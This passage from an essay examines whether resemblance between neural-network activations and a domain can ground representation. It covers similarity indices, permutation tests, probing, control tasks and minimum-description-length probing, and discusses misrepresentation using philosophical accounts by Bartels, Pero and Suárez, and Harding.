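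Kornblith and colleagues also prove a result about similarity indices, formulas that take two networks' activations for the same inputs and return a score. If an index ignores all invertible linear maps, which stretch, rotate or skew the state space without losing information, it gives the same score to every full-rank representation with at least as many dimensions as there are examples. It may seem reasonable to ignore these maps because changing the next layer's weights can compensate for them, leaving the network's output exactly as it was.

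Let X be the matrix of activations for n examples, with n rows and p columns, where p is at least n and no row is a weighted sum of the others. Let Y be another matrix of the same kind. We can add rows to X until it becomes a square, invertible matrix X′, and do the same with Y to get Y′. The map A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and turns X into Y. Since invertible linear maps don't change the index's score, X and Y must score the same against any third representation, even if X holds a trained network's activations and Y holds random numbers.

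The result also matters for probes, because *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) shows that invertible linear maps of the features don't change the lowest loss a linear probe can reach. With enough dimensions, the best linear probe fits its training data equally well whether the features come from a trained network or from noise.

Kornblith and colleagues conclude that a similarity index should ignore rotations and uniform changes of scale, but not every invertible linear map. They give reasons that don't depend on the theorem. Gradient descent is sensitive to which directions in the state space are large. Distances between examples depend mostly on those directions, and they come out similar in networks trained from different starting points. This partly explains why a match under straight-line distance should count for more than a match under an arbitrary relation,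 but it doesn't show that distance determines what a network's states represent.

### What does testing on unseen items remove?

Cover's count and the regression example describe scores on the items used to fit the mapping. Scores on new items are much worse. If coin flips decide the labels, a probe that fits 4,097 of them perfectly will still get only about half of the new ones right. In the regression example, if the features are normally distributed, predictions for new items have about twice the squared error of guessing the average.

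Cover studied a related question: how often does a successful fit determine the label of a new point? Suppose the states for A and B carry the label "west" and those for C and D carry "east". A new state at position 3.5 falls on the eastern side of every cut-off that fits the old labels. A state at position 2 could go either way. For random labels in a space of many dimensions, Cover's formula implies that almost every new point is ambiguous like this until the labelled points outnumber the dimensions by two to one. Even at three to one, about half of new points are ambiguous. Fitting the old items therefore comes nowhere near guaranteeing success on new ones, and a probe that does succeed has found some regularity. (Cover set aside the bunching of real categories, which makes new points easier to classify. But bunching is itself a regularity.)

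Goodman described a version of the same problem. Wherever the next point on a graph falls, some curve passes through it and all the earlier points, so the new point resembles them in that respect. Testing a probe on unseen items makes the researcher choose a curve before seeing the next point, which removes most of the credit the probe would otherwise get for fitting noise.

Testing a probe on held-out inputs doesn't rule out properties that are arbitrary but computable from the input. Suppose the inputs are sentences that mention towns, and the label is "yes" if the town's name has an even number of letters. If the activations retain enough information about spelling, a sufficiently flexible probe could predict this label even for towns that weren't in its training data. If a coin toss for each town sets the label instead, a probe tested on new sentences about the same towns can succeed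 by identifying the town and using the label it memorized. Holding out whole towns rather than sentences would stop the probe from predicting the coin-toss labels better than chance, but it could still predict the letter-count labels.

A good score on unseen items therefore shows that a property is computable from the input and that the probe can recover it from the activations. A layer can fail this test if it has discarded the relevant information. But the test is weak for a layer that keeps most of the input, because any property that depends only on the input is then recoverable in principle. Control tasks measure how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels, and comparisons with untrained networks measure how much of the probe's score is due to training the network.

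### When the mapping is fixed in advance

The fixed version has nothing to fit, but a high score could still be a coincidence. We can find out how likely that is by pairing the same towns and states in all 24 possible ways and calculating the correlation between the two sets of distances for each pairing.

| Correlation | Number of pairings |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 |
| 0.52 | 2 |
| 0.24 | 4 |
| −0.05 | 8 |
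| −0.33 | 6 |
| −0.61 | 2 |

The average score is exactly zero, so this measure gives arbitrary pairings no built-in advantage. Eight of the 24 pairings still have a positive score. Two of them, the original pairing and its mirror image, reach 0.80. The mirror image pairs A, B, C and D with the states at 4, 3, 1 and 0, respectively. A researcher who paired towns with states at random would get 0.80 one time in twelve.

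This calculation is a permutation test. A result usually counts as significant if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. The score of 0.80 does not meet that standard, mainly because there are only four towns. Even a perfect copy of the road, with states at positions 0, 1, 2 and 4, would get a perfect score in one random pairing out of 24. As with the orderings on single units, chance matches quickly become rarer as towns are added, so the fixed version of the objection is strong only for small domains.

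### Permutation tests in recent research

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) applies this idea to a prominent hypothesis about neural networks. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks get larger, they come to represent their inputs in increasingly similar ways, even when one processes images and another text. Supporters take this to suggest that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, high similarity scores would be evidence of more than a coincidental match.

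Gröger and colleagues found two ways in which such scores rise with the size of the networks alone, one of which concerns width. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), introduced by Kornblith and colleagues, adds up the squares of the correspondences between the units of two networks. Unrelated units have small accidental correspondences, and these accumulate because squares are never negative. The chance score of the raw index therefore grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of examples. Scores based on nearest neighbours have a much lower chance score. With n examples, the expected overlap between an example's k nearest neighbours in two unrelated networks is k/(n − 1), or about 1 per cent when k = 10 and n = 1,024.

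The other concerns depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 2 layers each give 4 comparisons, while two with 128 layers each give 16,384. In simulations with pure noise, the best CKA score was higher for the deeper pair. Picking the best layer after seeing the scores restores some of the freedom that fixing the mapping was supposed to remove.

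Their correction shuffles the examples of one network many times and recalculates the score after each shuffle. It then takes a cut-off τ that shuffled scores rarely exceed, usually at the 5 per cent level, and rescales the observed score s as

max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0],

for an index whose maximum is 1. When the reported score is the best over all layers, each shuffle has to apply to every layer at once, and the researcher takes the best score again each time. Correcting the individual layer comparisons and then picking the best one still inflates the result. On the road, counting each of the 24 pairings once, the cut-off is 0.80 and the corrected score is 0.

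The correction made a large difference to the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis. The researchers compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching text. Correction lowered the correlation between a pair's linear CKA score and the language model's performance ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. For the overlap of nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that capable networks are increasingly alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. This is awkward for anyone who wants to base representation on resemblance between distances, because the evidence that holds up best concerns a looser relation.

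Other studies use similar tests. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies the same correction to all of its alignment measures, including the choice of best layer. In neuroscience, *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) takes pairs of monkey visual neurons and correlates the similarity of their activity with the similarity of image and text models' descriptions of the pictures that excite each neuron most. It tests these correlations against shuffled labels.

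A permutation test has to shuffle things that would be interchangeable if there were no real relationship. If a data set contains ten photographs of each town, shuffling all the photographs freely breaks up groups that belong together, which may make false positives more likely. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for such cases.

More importantly for the philosophical question, two things can match by more than chance without either representing the other. Two prints from the same photographic negative match in such detail that any permutation test would find the match significant, but as Goodman pointed out, neither print is a picture of the other.

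### Which version threatens real practice?

Even with a fixed mapping and a permutation test, researchers have to decide which items to compare. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) measured how much this choice matters, using vowels in fifteen languages. Vowels are suitable because phoneticians can plot them by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, without using any of the networks being tested. The study compared distances between vowels on this plot with distances between them in 27 representations, including speech models, audio codecs and simple spectral features.

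Trained speech and audio models typically scored 0.90, against 0.85 for the spectral features. Their average advantage was about 0.05, but changing which vowel categories entered the comparison, while keeping their number the same, moved the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average. A model trained only on images scored 0.33 on the same scale, so a score well above zero isn't much evidence that a network has learned anything about vowels. The rankings of models were reasonably stable when the categories changed, but comparisons between languages were not. A permutation test doesn't address this sensitivity, because it holds the chosen categories fixed.

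The unrestricted version threatens philosophical definitions that require only some mapping and some relation. It poses little threat to research, because training a linear probe or comparing two distance tables already restricts which relations count. The fixed version is a practical problem for small samples and for studies that pick the best of many layers, but permutation tests deal with most of it. They don't account for decisions such as the choice of vowels, so studies should report results for several reasonable options.

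The fitted version of the objection should worry researchers most. Testing on unseen items and correcting for chance deal with noise, but they do not rule out the many properties that a probe can compute from activations whether or not the network uses them. More data will not solve this, because a larger sample only strengthens the evidence that the probe can compute the property.

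## What does the objection do to the line between misrepresenting and not representing?

A map that puts town C a kilometre too far east misrepresents the road, but a bus ticket doesn't misrepresent it, however badly its creases match the towns, because the ticket doesn't represent the road at all. Any theory of representation has to distinguish these cases, and a theory based on resemblance alone can use only the degree of resemblance to do so.

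Suppose a navigation network puts its states for the towns in the wrong places, with C at 0, A at 1, D at 3 and B at 4. The distances between these states correlate with the distances on the road at −0.61, the lowest score that these four positions allow. The network uses these states to plan routes, so it sends drivers the wrong way. A researcher then pairs the towns with four states of a chess network and happens to get a correlation of 0.80. The chess network scores higher, even though it is natural to say that it doesn't represent the road and that the navigation network misrepresents it.

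### If there is no minimum

Suppose first that any resemblance at all is enough for representation. Under one fixed measure, some states still fail to represent, since only 8 of the 24 pairings on the road score above zero. But a network's states stand in many relations, and almost any state will resemble almost any domain a little under one of them. Nearly every state then misrepresents nearly every domain instead of simply failing to represent it. The chess network, for example, is a poor map of the road, a poor family tree and a poor chart of the tides.

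Some accounts avoid this result without setting a minimum, but they rely on something besides resemblance. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, requires a state to carry information about a feature, measured as mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Any amount above zero is enough. Yetman accepts that almost everything is correlated with almost everything else, so this condition excludes very little, and the account relies on conditions about behaviour to exclude other cases. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but on this account it doesn't represent the ink, because it plays no causal role in any ink-related behaviour of the person using it.

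### Where would a minimum lie?

No single R² threshold works for every regression, because noise fits better when there are more activations relative to items. In the earlier example, with 50 activations and 101 items, noise had an average R² of 0.5, so a minimum of 0.4 would admit it about nine times in ten. With 50 activations and 1,001 items, noise averages 0.05 and would essentially never reach 0.4. To admit noise only 5 per cent of the time, the minimum would have to be about 0.6 with 101 items and about 0.07 with 1,001. With 500 activations and 1,001 items, noise averages 0.5 again.

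This is ordinary statistics if the minimum is a standard of evidence, but it is very odd if the minimum is part of what makes something a representation. A researcher who adds 900 towns to the list lowers the minimum from 0.6 to 0.07 without changing the network, and a longer list can hardly make the network's states start to represent the road.

A defender could apply the minimum only to scores on unseen items, which fitting noise does not raise. This would mostly stop noise from affecting which networks meet the minimum, but it would also remove the only reason anyone had for choosing a particular minimum. Once a score is reliably above chance, some relation holds between the states and the domain, and there is no statistical reason to demand 0.9 rather than 0.3. One could set the minimum at the score of an untrained network, but that choice would also need a philosophical defence.

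A minimum degree of resemblance doesn't help with very small domains. Artiga discusses a cell in a cricket's ear that is on when a hunting bat's ultrasound is present and off otherwise. The cell fires 50 times faster when on, and in the example the ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of background noise, so one relation between the two states matches one relation between the two sounds. The match is perfect, but two states can match any two items in this way, including day and night.

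### One set of states, many domains

The cricket's cell also shows that resemblance leaves content indeterminate. If the cell represents ultrasound and silence because it matches them, it should also represent day and night, which it matches equally well. Larger domains reduce this problem but don't remove it. Pero and Suárez (2016), in *Varieties of Misrepresentation and Homomorphism*, accept that every real object has many structures, perhaps infinitely many, depending on how one describes it.

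Letting a state represent whatever it resembles most is worse, because it rules out error. The four states at 0, 1, 3 and 4 score 0.80 against our road, but 1 against any road with towns at kilometres 0, 1, 3 and 4. If the best match determines the content, the states accurately represent that other road rather than misrepresenting ours. The same happens with every mistake a network could make, because some possible domain always fits the mistaken states exactly. We can say that the state for C is in the wrong place only if we already know that it is a state for C on this road.

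### What happens to the three claims about degree?

The objection doesn't refute the accuracy claim. If something other than resemblance makes the four states represent our road, the score of 0.80 can measure how accurately they represent it, even if they would score as well or better against other roads. A portrait of one twin is still a portrait of that twin even if it looks more like the other. The score still depends on a choice of relation, but so does any assessment of a map.

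The objection does much more damage to the threshold view. Besides the difficulty of placing the minimum, the view allows only errors of a limited size. If the minimum is 0.3, the navigation network that scores −0.61 doesn't represent the road at all, so the view can't count it as misrepresenting the road, even though it misdirects drivers.

Defenders of the graded-status claim can point out that "tall" is a useful word even though everyone has some height. They might accept that a bus ticket represents the road to degree 0.01. But unlike height, a representation can be incorrect, and the graded-status claim uses a single scale for both status and correctness. A map therefore becomes less of a map as it gets less accurate, and a very bad map is the same case as something that barely represents anything. According to the objection, unrelated things can also have fairly high scores, so the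 claim ranks the chess network above the navigation network.

### Bartels on content and target

A defender of resemblance could try to allow for misrepresentation by adding a second factor. Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, does this by separating a representation's content from its target. Homomorphism determines the content, which consists of all the structures that the representation could correctly represent. A "representational mechanism", which can be somebody's intention or a causal process, then picks out the target.

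Pero and Suárez illustrate the proposal with a model B and four other structures, A₁ to A₄. Only A₁ and A₂ stand in the required homomorphism to B, so they make up its content. If the mechanism picks A₁ as the target, B represents it correctly. If the mechanism picks A₃, B misrepresents it, because A₃ isn't part of B's content. B doesn't represent A₄ at all, because A₄ is neither its target nor part of its content. This seems to give the three-way distinction that a simple resemblance theory lacks.

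Pero and Suárez object that homomorphism contributes nothing to the distinction between A₃ and A₄. Both lie outside the content, and B misrepresents A₃ but not A₄ only because the mechanism picked A₃ and not A₄. They conclude that representation requires being picked and doesn't require homomorphism, since B represents A₃, though wrongly, without it.

They also describe a mistake that concerns only content, in which B's target is A₁ but someone takes it to be A₂ because A₂ has the right structure. For example, a traveller might use a map of one valley in another that happens to have the same layout. No fact about structure can reveal this mistake, because the map fits both valleys equally well.

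Their remaining argument is about inaccuracy and applies directly to degrees of resemblance. A model *abstracts* when it leaves out a relation that holds in the target, and *pretends* when it contains one that doesn't. The billiard-ball model of a gas does both. Billiard balls are hard and shiny, unlike molecules, and nothing in the model corresponds to the free expansion of a gas. Bartels's version of homomorphism requires every relation in the target to have a counterpart in the model and vice versa, so it rules out both abstraction and pretence.

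A single wrong distance violates both requirements. Towns B and C are one kilometre apart, but their states are two units apart. The relation "one apart" therefore holds between the towns but not the states, and "two apart" holds between the states but not the towns. Bartels responds to such cases by weakening the requirements so that fewer relations need to carry over. The content becomes poorer as fewer relations carry over, until "in an extreme case, no content will be left".

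Bartels's account is graded but sets no minimum. Pero and Suárez reply that a requirement isn't a requirement if some or even all relations may fail it. The triviality objection strengthens their reply. If one may choose the relations freely, some structure always carries over, so Bartels's extreme case, in which all relations fail, almost never arises.

Pero and Suárez seem right that the mechanism, rather than homomorphism, draws the line between misrepresenting and not representing. Their claim that the mechanism is enough by itself is less secure. Someone can declare that a pepper pot stands for a general, but it's not obvious that the pot then represents the general in the way a map represents a road. Ghins, in *The structural view of representation*, holds that representing also involves transferring structure from the target, which is necessary but not sufficient for success. A defender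 of this view has to say how much structure is enough, which again requires a minimum.

In what survives of Bartels's theory, the mechanism determines whether B represents something and what it represents, while structure determines whether it does so correctly. Pero and Suárez accept this role for structure in assessing accuracy. The exchange therefore doesn't undermine the claim about accuracy, but it doesn't support the claim that structure determines whether B represents something or what it represents.

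It also leaves open what mechanism could determine what a state represents in a neural network. A mapmaker's intentions determine which road a map represents. A network's inputs cause its states, but too many features of an input have a causal influence for causation alone to settle what a state represents. A sentence about town C affects the activations through its spelling and length as well as through the town it mentions.

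### Harding's three criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes criteria for networks that researchers can test. Harding treats them as building blocks for a theory rather than as a definition. They concern a pattern of activations, meaning the activations that a layer produces across all the inputs of some task, and a property of those inputs, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. The pattern represents the property if:

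- the pattern carries information about the property;
- the system uses that information to perform the task;
- it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations on a particular input to misrepresent the property.

The test for information is whether a probe can predict the property from unseen activations with an average loss below some threshold. The loss is low when the probe gives the correct labels high probabilities. The activations must carry at least as much information about the property as its entropy (the uncertainty about it before the activations are known) minus the loss.

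The problem of setting a minimum arises here too. Suppose a probe passes if its loss is at most 0.5 bits. If half the nouns are singular, the entropy is 1 bit, and a probe that passes shows that the activations carry at least half a bit. If 90 per cent are singular, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and a probe that ignores the activations and always gives "singular" a probability of 90 per cent passes with a loss of 0.47. So the threshold has to depend on how evenly the property divides the inputs, as well as on the number of items and dimensions. Harding says that the point at which we call something a representation depends on what we want to explain. That is sensible advice for researchers, but it means that the minimum isn't a fact about the network.

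Many correlations satisfy the information criterion in any case. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the objection that correlations are easy to find and don't guarantee that a network specifically represents what a probe finds. The use criterion has to exclude the correlations that aren't representations, much as some philosophers require that a system exploit a resemblance for it to count as representation.

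To test whether a model uses information about a property, a researcher edits its activations so that plausible probes become less certain about that property, while their predictions about other properties stay roughly the same. If the model was using the information, its output should then get worse in a way that fits what was removed. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If removing the information about number changes this to 50 per cent each, that is evidence that the model was using it. If the model switches to "was" instead, its performance may fall just as far, but this isn't evidence that it was using number, because "was" is also singular.

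Researchers can test for misrepresentation in a similar way, by editing the activations towards the correct label. Harding imagines that the language model BERT marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone attributes the error to BERT treating "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, changing the activations only so that plausible probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should raise BERT's confidence that the sentence is grammatical.

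This gives a better account of the line than a single score can, because it distinguishes a low average score from a particular mistake. Whether the network represents a property depends on the whole pattern, while a mistake concerns one input. If the pattern carries no information about parts of speech, the network doesn't represent them. If the pattern carries that information and the network uses it, but the activations for "waltzes" indicate a verb, the network misrepresents that word.

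Yetman rejects the third criterion. A driver who keeps to the highways would do as well with a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right as with a perfect map, so misrepresentation doesn't by itself explain failure. Someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost. These cases show that accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for success, but they don't count against Harding's criterion, which only requires that error be possible. The Toronto map meets that criterion because it is wrong about most of the city.

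### When is a wrong answer an error?

Harding's test for misrepresentation needs a correct label to edit towards. Geiger and colleagues, a team that includes Harding, show that calling a deviation an error takes a further decision. They suppose that a network that compares pairs of objects almost carries out a simple algorithm with a variable for whether the two objects are the same. For one pair of different objects, the network enters the state it normally enters for identical objects and gives the wrong answer. We want to say that it misrepresents the pair as the same.

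But another algorithm fits the network perfectly. Its variable is the same as the original one, except that it also takes the value "same" for the awkward pair. Under this algorithm, the network's answer is correct. To call the answer an error, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well.

A small example shows how much depends on this preference. A network classifies pairs of shapes as "same" or "different". Each shape is a circle, an oval, a square or a triangle, which gives 16 ordered pairs. The network classifies 15 of them correctly, but outputs "same" for the circle followed by the oval. There are three candidate rules for what it is doing.

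| | Circle, then oval | Oval, then circle | Pairs matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's answer | same | different | |
| "Same" if the shapes are identical | different | different | 15 of 16 |
| "Same" if they have equally many corners | same | same | 15 of 16 |
| "Same" if identical, or a circle and then an oval | same | different | 16 of 16 |

The rule with the best fit implies that the network never makes a mistake. The two simpler rules each imply exactly one mistake, but not the same one. If the network's state is about identity, the network is wrong about the circle followed by the oval. If the state is about corners, the network is right about that pair and wrong about the oval followed by the circle. Both rules match 15 pairs, so the degree of fit can't determine which of them gives the state's content, and therefore can't determine which answer is the mistake.

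Geiger and colleagues suggest some reasons for preferring a simpler algorithm. Simple algorithms may predict better, and one could test this here by showing the network a square and a long rectangle, which have the same number of corners but aren't identical. A larger system around the network might also tend to correct some of the network's answers as mistakes, which would make the simpler algorithm a kind of ideal that the network is moving towards. These are good reasons, but none of them is that the network resembles the simpler algorithm more closely, and which algorithm counts as simpler depends on vocabulary. "Identical, or a circle and then an oval" seems complicated because English has no single word for it.

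Intervening on the network doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose a researcher replaces the network's state for the circle followed by the oval with its usual state for different shapes. The answer changes to "different". All three rules predict this, because each has a variable that controls the answer. Harding's test counts the change as a correction only if "different" is the better answer, which depends on the task's measure of success. The original answer was wrong if the training labels marked whether the shapes were identical, but right if they marked whether the shapes had the same number of corners.

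## What do control tasks show about a probe's success?

Harding's first criterion is that a probe can predict a property from a network's activations. A probe can sometimes do this by memorising, as it can with coin-toss labels for the four towns. A probe that correctly predicts whether the town in each sentence has a railway station may also have memorised the answer for each town.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) test this worry by training the same kind of probe twice, once on the real labels and once on arbitrary ones, and comparing the scores. Researchers still use versions of this method.

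### Giving every word a random label

Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a language model that produces an activation pattern for each word in a sentence. Their main task was to predict a word's part of speech from its pattern, using 45 tags such as "singular noun". For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of these tags at random, with roughly the same frequencies as in the real data. Each word kept its tag in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb and "ran" as a preposition.

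It matters that the tag stays fixed. If every occurrence of "dog" had its own random tag, no probe could predict the next one, and the control score would just be chance. With one tag per word, a probe can get new sentences right, but only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A control task deliberately uses an arbitrary relation of the kind Newman described. Two words might share a tag, for example, only because a random draw put them on the same list. Newman's relations always produce a match because nothing limits how one may define them on the states, but a probe can fail at a control task because it has to find the arbitrary grouping in the activations with a limited kind of mapping. Selectivity measures how much more easily the probe reads out the real grouping than the arbitrary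 one. Whether this answers Newman's objection in principle is a separate question.

### How much can a probe memorise?

Hewitt and Liang also tested a harder task, in which the probe must find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In "the dog barked", "dog" depends on "barked". The control version gives each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary rule, so that it always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The simplest probe for this task was bilinear. It scores a pair of words by multiplying their activations together with learned weights.

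| Task and probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

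Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units improved accuracy on real part-of-speech tags by only 0.1 points, but improved accuracy on the control task's arbitrary tags by 21.6 points. The larger probe has far more room to memorise tags. ELMo's patterns have 1,024 activations, so a linear probe for 45 tags has about 46,000 weights, while the probe with one hidden layer has over a million. Even the linear probe learned 71 per cent of the arbitrary tags, so using a simple probe does not rule out memorising.

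Researchers often try to constrain probes with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Dropout did not reliably improve selectivity, and on parts of speech it lowered the two-layer probe's selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4. Drastically shrinking the hidden layer worked much better, raising the one-layer probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and leaving its accuracy on the real task at 97.2.

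On the dependency task, the bilinear probe was the most selective but the least accurate, and Hewitt and Liang infer that it can't extract some information about grammar. They accept that a researcher might reasonably choose a less selective probe here, so selectivity alone can't determine which probe to use.

They also compared ELMo's two main layers. A linear probe scored 97.2 on the first layer and 96.6 on the second, which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech slightly better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, so probes there can use it to predict the part of speech.

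That is plausible, but the whole rise in selectivity comes from lower accuracy on the control task, which fell by 6.0 points, from 71.2 to 65.2, while accuracy on the real task fell by 0.6. The second layer makes arbitrary tags harder to learn, but these figures are no evidence that it makes parts of speech easier to read. A layer can become more selective for a property just by losing information about something else.

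### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks reward memorisation. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence. In a control task it always has the same tag, so the task has none of the ambiguity that makes real language hard. The best solution is a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. If 3 per cent of the test words are new and the guess is right for 15 per cent of them, the table scores 1 − 0.03 × 0.85, or about 97 per cent.

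A researcher who picks the probe with the highest selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues question this preference because knowing a language involves a great deal of memorising. This is a good argument against choosing probes by selectivity alone, but a weaker one against using control tasks to interpret a score. If the probe's weights store the pairing of words with tags, that structure belongs to the probe, whereas a theory of resemblance needs it to be in the network's states.

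Their more fundamental argument concerns the mutual information between a layer's activations R and a property T,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the entropy of T and H(T | R) is what remains of it once the activations are known. As in Harding's test, a probe's average loss gives an upper limit on the second term. A better probe gives a tighter limit, so someone who wants to measure information should use the best probe available, however complicated. On this view there is no difference between a probe that finds linguistic structure in the activations and one that learns the task from them.

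However, a perfect probe would find no more information about a sentence's grammar in any layer of a network than the sentence itself contains. The network computes its activations from the input, and processing can lose information about a property but never add any. Pimentel and colleagues add the mild assumption that BERT never produces the same activations for two different sentences. One could then in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so they carry exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does.

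If each of the four towns is equally likely, it takes 2 bits to say which one a sentence is about. The navigation network's states at 0, 1, 3 and 4 carry both bits because they are all different. Four different states of the chess network would also carry both bits if each occurred with a different town. Both sets of states would then carry complete information about every fixed property of the towns, including their positions, their populations and the results of the coin tosses. A graded account that measured degree by information would have to give both networks the same score for all of these properties.

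### Removing context instead of scrambling labels

Pimentel and colleagues still want a baseline, so they propose *control functions*. A control task keeps the activations and replaces the labels. A control function keeps the labels and replaces the activations with something that contains less information. In their experiments, the replacement was a single vector for each word, which stays the same whatever the sentence. The "gain" is how much more the original activations reveal about the property:

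gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)),

where c is the control function. This measures what the surrounding sentence contributes.

They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which supplies a learned vector for each word, in eleven languages. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. fastText's vectors reduced it to 0.39 bits and BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23, so BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits, or 4.4 per cent of the initial uncertainty. The gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages. For labels that describe the grammatical relation between two words, it was positive in every language but never exceeded about 12 per cent.

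In Turkish, the estimated gain for parts of speech was −0.13 bits. The true gain cannot be negative, since BERT's activations determine which word they belong to. The estimate was negative because the data were limited and the probes imperfect. The small gains are therefore weak evidence about how much BERT's activations contain, but they suggest that most of what a probe needs for tagging is available from single words.

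A perfect measurement of the gain would equal the information that sentences add to single words, which is a fact about language and not about BERT in particular. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that researchers should find a rigorous way to measure how easily one can extract information from a layer, and stop asking how much the layer contains.

### Measuring ease by the length of a message

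Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has a list of words with their activations and labels, while Bob has only the activations. They measure how many bits Alice has to send for Bob to recover every label.

In one version, Alice sends a small first block of labels uncompressed, and both of them train the same probe on it. If the probe gives the next correct label a probability of p, Alice can send that label in about −log₂ p bits, so labels the probe predicts correctly with high confidence take almost no bits. After each block, they retrain the probe on everything sent so far. The total number of bits is high if the probe needs many examples before it predicts well.

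For example, suppose 500 different words each occur twice, giving 1,000 yes-or-no labels. If the labels follow a simple rule that the probe learns from the first 100, Alice sends 100 bits for those. If the probe then gives each remaining label a probability of 99 per cent, the other 900 take about 13 bits, making about 113 in total. If a coin toss sets each word's label instead, no probe can predict the label the first time the word appears, so Alice needs about 500 bits even with a probe that memorises perfectly.

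In a second version, Alice sends the trained probe along with the labels, so a complicated probe makes the message longer. Voita and Titov used both versions on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, with a probe that had two hidden layers. The message lengths below come from the second version. Layer 0 contains ELMo's patterns for single words, before the network takes the rest of the sentence into account.

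| ELMo layer | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Real labels (kilobits) | Control labels (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, selectivity is −2.6, which means the probe predicts the arbitrary tags more accurately than the real ones. But the message for the arbitrary tags is about 1.6 times as long, because the probe needs a much more complicated rule to reach that higher accuracy. Across ten probe designs at layer 0, the message was shorter for the real tags in all ten, while accuracy was higher for the arbitrary tags in eight.

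The message lengths also help compare ELMo's layers. Sending the real tags takes 85 kilobits using layer 1 and 103 using layer 2, so parts of speech are easier to extract from layer 1. The arbitrary tags need longer messages at each successive layer. This supports the view that layer 2 is more selective because it has lost information about word identity, or at least made that information harder to extract.

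Message length measures ease of extraction better than selectivity does, but it still depends on what Alice and Bob agree on beforehand. If their probe already contained the list of arbitrary tags, those tags would take almost no bits to send. Ordinary probes contain no such list, which is a good reason to use them. How easy something is to extract therefore always depends on the kind of probe used.

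### What should the researcher randomise?

Researchers have since adapted control tasks to many other questions, so two studies that both report selectivity may have subtracted scores on quite different controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) reports two kinds of selectivity for the same probe.

In one experiment, researchers let language models reason step by step and recorded an internal state for each word or word fragment the model wrote. They then copied each state into a run in which the same model had to answer at once, and noted whether it now answered correctly. A linear probe predicted this outcome from the state alone. For one layer of the model LLaMA 3.1 8B, the probe's average score over 25 tasks was 0.836, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A score of 0.836 means that, given a randomly chosen successful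 state and a randomly chosen failed one, the probe ranks the successful one higher about 84 per cent of the time.

States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so the probe might only be detecting how early a state comes. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested this with two controls:

- The first gives every position in the reasoning one fixed random label, much as Hewitt and Liang did for words. A probe can learn these labels only by working out a state's position. It scored 0.615, for a selectivity of 0.221.
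- The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but which states succeed there becomes random. A probe scored 0.552, for a selectivity of 0.284.

The first control shows how well a probe can exploit position when the labels depend only on position. The second shows how much of the real score could come from differences in success rate between positions, which is closer to the original worry. Neither control gives the "true" selectivity. Selectivity is usually higher under the second control, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 0.199, compared with 0.219 under the first.

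Some control tasks are impossible to learn. If a researcher gives each question in a multiple-choice quiz a random letter as its control label, and tests the probe only on questions it has not seen, memorising letters doesn't help and the control probe can only guess. Subtracting the control score then corrects for guessing, but it doesn't measure how well the probe memorises.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues for leaving out control tasks in such cases. The study probes language models for the number of times a letter occurs in a word, and no word appears in both the training and test data. A probe therefore cannot succeed by memorising words, and the study concludes that its results reflect what the activations contain.

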